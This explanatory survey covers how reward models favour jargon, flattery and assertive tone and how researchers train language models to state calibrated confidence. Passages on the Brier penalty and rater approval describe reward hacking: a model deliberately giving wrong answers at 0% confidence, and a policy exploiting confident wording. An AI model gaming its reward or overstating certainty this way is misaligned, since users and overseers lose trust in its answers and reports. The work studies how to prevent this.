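Developers can train a reward model not to favor an appealing manner, and they can reward the policy for stating realistic confidence. Both help in tests. When irrelevant features changed, two reward models reversed about a third of their correct verdicts without extra training examples and about a tenth with them. Rewards for calibration removed most of a model's overconfidence on questions like those it trained on. But a reward model may learn to mark down a feature even in good answers, and a model that states a realistic percentage can still write assertive prose.

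### Adding well-presented wrong answers

Researchers can weaken a reward model's preference for a feature, such as jargon, by adding training pairs in which the rejected answer has that feature.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used a method called counterfactual data augmentation. They took pairs from their reward models' training data in which neither answer had a given feature, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. They then trained the models further on pairs of the original preferred answer and the rewritten rejected one, along with some ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

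After this training, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of the test pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the answer with more of the feature fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. But the models moved closer to people on only three of the five features:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (points) |
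|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The reward models originally chose lists about as often as people did, and flattering answers slightly less often than people did. Training them to avoid both made their choices less like people's. Developers therefore need to know how much people like a feature before they train a model against it, though they may want a model to choose flattering answers less often than people do.

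Zhou and colleagues made the added answers harder to reject. GPT-4o wrote new answers that contained subtle errors and emphasized a misleading feature, such as an assertive tone. It then checked whether the original winner was still better, and this check removed 11.9% of the new examples. The reward models learned to score the winner above both the original loser and the new wrong answers.

The table compares models trained on ordinary preference data with models that were also trained on the new examples. The flip rate is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong when the researchers change irrelevant features.

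| Model | Flip rate | Correct before the changes | Correct after the changes | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B reward model | 33.3% → 12.2% | 77.0% → 75.5% | 56.9% → 80.5% | 89.9% → 90.6% | 60.9% → 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model | 31.2% → 9.3% | 79.8% → 77.2% | 60.0% → 83.7% | 89.4% → 89.9% | 60.6% → 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B AI judge | 20.7% → 10.8% | 73.1% → 72.1% | 64.9% → 77.4% | 80.4% → 79.7% | 53.4% → 49.7% |

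Most of the improvement came from the new examples. Training the Qwen reward model on them with its original training formula lowered its flip rate to 14.4%. Scores on most general tests fell only slightly, though all three models lost 2.6 to 4.0 points on JudgeBench. Adding many more of these examples did not help the AI judge. With as many of them as ordinary pairs, its flip rate was 11.9% and its RewardBench score fell to 75.2%.

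These flip rates cover all the biases together, and Zhou and colleagues don't give a separate figure for assertiveness after training. Two PhD students checked 14 of the assertive training answers and found that 12 had the intended tone and that the original winner was still better in 13 cases.

### Ignoring a feature or penalizing it

A reward model that ignored irrelevant features would be about equally accurate before and after the changes to the answers, but the retrained models were 5.0 and 6.5 points more accurate afterwards. Most of the changes added the appealing feature to the worse answer and removed it from the better one, so a model could gain accuracy by counting the feature against an answer. The retraining could easily have taught this, because the added examples put the feature in losing answers. The filter that removed unclear pairs from the test may also explain part of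 the gain.

If a feature such as confidence predicts correctness, penalizing it is worse than ignoring it. Suppose 70% of confident answers and 50% of hedged ones are right, and a judge that can't check the facts compares a random answer of each kind. Only the confident answer is right in 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of pairs, and only the hedged answer is right in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. Among these pairs, a judge that always prefers the confident answer picks the right one 70% of the time, one that ignores tone and guesses does so 50% of the time, and one that always prefers the hedged answer does so 30% of the time.

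Real corrections involve the same trade-off. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that two older fixes for length bias made reward models more accurate when the shorter answer was better, but often less accurate when the longer one was. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a moderate correction greatly reduced the bias and gave the best RewardBench accuracy, while a stronger one removed more bias but sharply lowered accuracy.

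Making a reward model ignore tone can be worthwhile even when a confident tone is informative, because it stops being informative once training has made the policy use it everywhere. Such a reward model may score current answers slightly less accurately but be harder for the policy to exploit.

It is also not always clear which features are irrelevant. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) assumes that an answer's true reward depends only on qualities such as factuality and relevance. But one of Zhou and colleagues' examples is a request for 2 plus 2 "but spooky". The winning answer gives 4 in a spooky voice, and the losing one says the sum is "undoubtedly" 666. The losing answer is arithmetically wrong, but some users would find it the better joke. A reward model trained on many such pairs might learn to penalize playful answers as well as overconfident ones.

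### Changing the reward model's internals

Researchers can also correct a reward model without retraining it. *SteerRM* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. The method compares answers that differ in style, finds features that respond strongly and consistently to the difference, and suppresses them when the model scores new answers. Across six reward models, it raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on the hardest part of RM-Bench and preserved overall performance.

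The causally motivated method also intervenes when the model scores an answer, by changing neurons associated with particular biases. It made reward models more accurate on pairs where length or exclamation marks pointed to the wrong answer, but less accurate on the equivalent pairs for a bias related to paragraphs. Exclamation marks are the closest any of these methods comes to charisma, and none of them targets humor.

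*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests this kind of change on confidence. Before the change, reward models scored direct answers higher than uncertain ones, whether or not the direct answers were correct. Afterwards, they penalized uncertainty less in every experiment.

The researchers also attached statements of low, medium or high confidence to answers. A good reward model should prefer high confidence for correct answers and low confidence for incorrect ones. After the change, the correlation between Skywork-Qwen-8B's preferred confidence level and the answer's correctness doubled to become the highest of any model tested. The model's scores evidently contained some information about correctness all along, but a general preference for confidence had partly hidden it.

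### Rewarding confidence only in good answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, trained a reward model to favor high confidence in good answers and low confidence in bad ones. They attached a random high confidence score (7 to 10) or low confidence score (0 to 3) to each answer in a preference dataset, then trained the reward model to give chosen answers a higher reward with the high score and rejected answers a higher reward with the low one. High confidence is the right choice in half of these comparisons, so the model can't do well by always favoring or always penalizing it.

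Their second method keeps the original reward model but adjusts its scores during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the score an answer gets after the researchers remove its stated confidence, and the average covers recent answers. If the average is 1, an answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 3 when its stated confidence is 100% and 1 when it is 0%. An answer that scores 0 gets a reward of −1 at 100% confidence and 1 at 0%.

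Leng and colleagues tested a Llama 3 8B model on six sets of questions. When it answered without first writing out its reasoning, its calibration error fell modestly, from an average of 0.41 after ordinary training to 0.37 with the first method and 0.33 with the second. Accuracy was about 54% in all three cases. On arithmetic word problems, the model was right about a tenth of the time but still reported being about 90% sure or more. Its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with a score that stayed near 0.55, where guessing would score 0.5.

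Both methods judge quality by the raters' choices or the reward model's score, so neither requires knowing which answers are correct. If raters chose a wrong answer because it sounded sure, the first method teaches the reward model to favor high confidence in that answer. The second removes the stated confidence score before the reward model scores the answer, but leaves any assertive wording in place.

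### Proper scoring rules

When developers know the correct answers, they can reward honest confidence directly with a proper scoring rule, a way of grading forecasts in which stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score, a common example, is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of question. Its expected penalty is

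0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

if it says 60%, and

0.6 × (1 − 1)² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.40

if it says 100%. Any other number also costs more than 0.24, so honesty is the best policy. Squaring the difference is essential. Without it, the model would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60% and only 0.40 for saying 100%, so exaggeration would pay.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine this penalty with the usual reward for being right:

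reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A model that is right with probability p and says so expects p − p(1 − p), which simplifies to p². For any given answer, the honest probability earns the most, and among honest answers the one most likely to be right earns the most. In the example, the model expects 0.36 if it says 60% and 0.20 if it says 100%. A reward for correctness alone would pay 0.6 either way.

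Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without the penalty. In one version, they used questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs so that the model would often have to guess.

| Test | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
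| | With penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other tests | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | With penalty | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics (trained separately) | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| | With penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Calibration improved greatly with almost no loss of accuracy. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the model trained only on correctness had no training in stating its confidence. But prompting that model to analyze its uncertainty first reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

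The benefit was smaller on unfamiliar tests, where the error of 0.21 was about half the original model's 0.40 but still large. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers when it tried the same question several times.

### When the penalty is too strong

Tan, Lin and colleagues compared a range of rewards on three small models in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026). Rewarding correctness alone generally produced the most overconfidence. Damani and colleagues' formula left a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model well calibrated on a set of mathematics problems.

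The Brier penalty alone was disastrous, with accuracy falling almost to zero. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and says it is 0% sure pays no penalty, which is the best possible result. The same temptation returns if the penalty counts too much. When it counts double, an honest model expects

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

which is negative whenever p is below 50%. On those questions, the model earns more by being wrong on purpose.

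When trained on questions with missing paragraphs, the Qwen model behaved much as this predicts. Compared with the reward for correctness alone, the doubled penalty lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. Accuracy fell to zero on one set of mathematics problems and hardly changed on another.

Tan and colleagues count abstaining as wrong, so these wrong answers include some that were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Users might prefer "Unknown" to a confident guess, but a model that never tries questions it could answer correctly 40% of the time withholds answers that might be useful.

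A reward that removes the incentive in theory can still give poor results in practice. One reward that Tan and colleagues proved free of the incentive lowered accuracy on the easier problems in one mathematics dataset from 53% to 33%. The proof covers which behavior earns the most reward, but training may not find that behavior.

### Does the stated confidence identify wrong answers?

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence scores don't help anyone identify which answers to doubt. If it is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer, its calibration error is zero but its discrimination is 0.5.

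*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this problem. Before calibration training, three models almost always stated one of a few high confidence levels, and fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below 50%. The numbers stayed clustered during training. In one model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward, accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

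This happens because reinforcement learning trains a model on the answers it generates, so the model gets almost no feedback on confidence levels it rarely states. If it nearly always says 90% or more, it seldom receives the higher reward that 30% would have earned. It can reduce its average error by shifting from one common number to another without learning which answers warrant less confidence.

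With three different calibration rewards, calibration error fell during training from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14. Discrimination also fell, from between 0.71 and 0.74 to between 0.64 and 0.68. This suggests that the models' confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On separate tests after training, however, it did become better:

| Qwen3-8B | Calibration error: mathematics / general | Discrimination: mathematics / general |
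|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.34 / 0.47 | 0.72 / 0.66 |
| Calibration reward | 0.14 / 0.31 | 0.82 / 0.69 |
| Examples with varied confidence, then the same reward | 0.09 / 0.18 | 0.86 / 0.71 |

One possible reason for the conflict is that training left out questions on which every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong. The model's confidence is probably least informative on the remaining questions, where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

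The last row of the table shows Wang and colleagues' remedy. Before the reinforcement learning, they generated 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 were right, the right answers got a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. They then trained the model on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level, using the reasoning only from correct answers. This improved both measures and raised accuracy by about two points. But the error on general questions was still 0.18, which leaves the model far from reliable outside mathematics.

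### Known answers and confident prose

These rewards require a way to check each answer, such as a stored solution or a program that verifies the mathematics. Developers mostly lack one where they rely on human feedback. They could substitute a rater's approval for correctness, but the model would then learn to predict approval. In the invented case where 80% of confident answers are approved but only 60% are right, a model that always answered confidently would get the highest reward by giving 80% as its chance of being right.

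Even with a perfect check of correctness, the reward may not affect how the answer sounds. Damani and colleagues' model writes its confidence as a number in a separate section after the answer, and the reward depends only on that number and on whether the answer is right, so the prose could stay just as assertive. Ghafouri and colleagues found that a model's stated certainty is only weakly related to how assertive its explanations are. If developers also reward the policy with a model trained on human preferences, that reward may still favor an assertive tone.

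Developers could show users the number or have the model adjust its wording to match it. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that matched wording would help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A more direct approach is to reward the wording. Damani and colleagues describe a method by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) in which one model answers, another infers how confident the answer sounds, and the first model's reward depends on that impression. According to Tan and colleagues, models trained this way were more willing to abstain when unsure.
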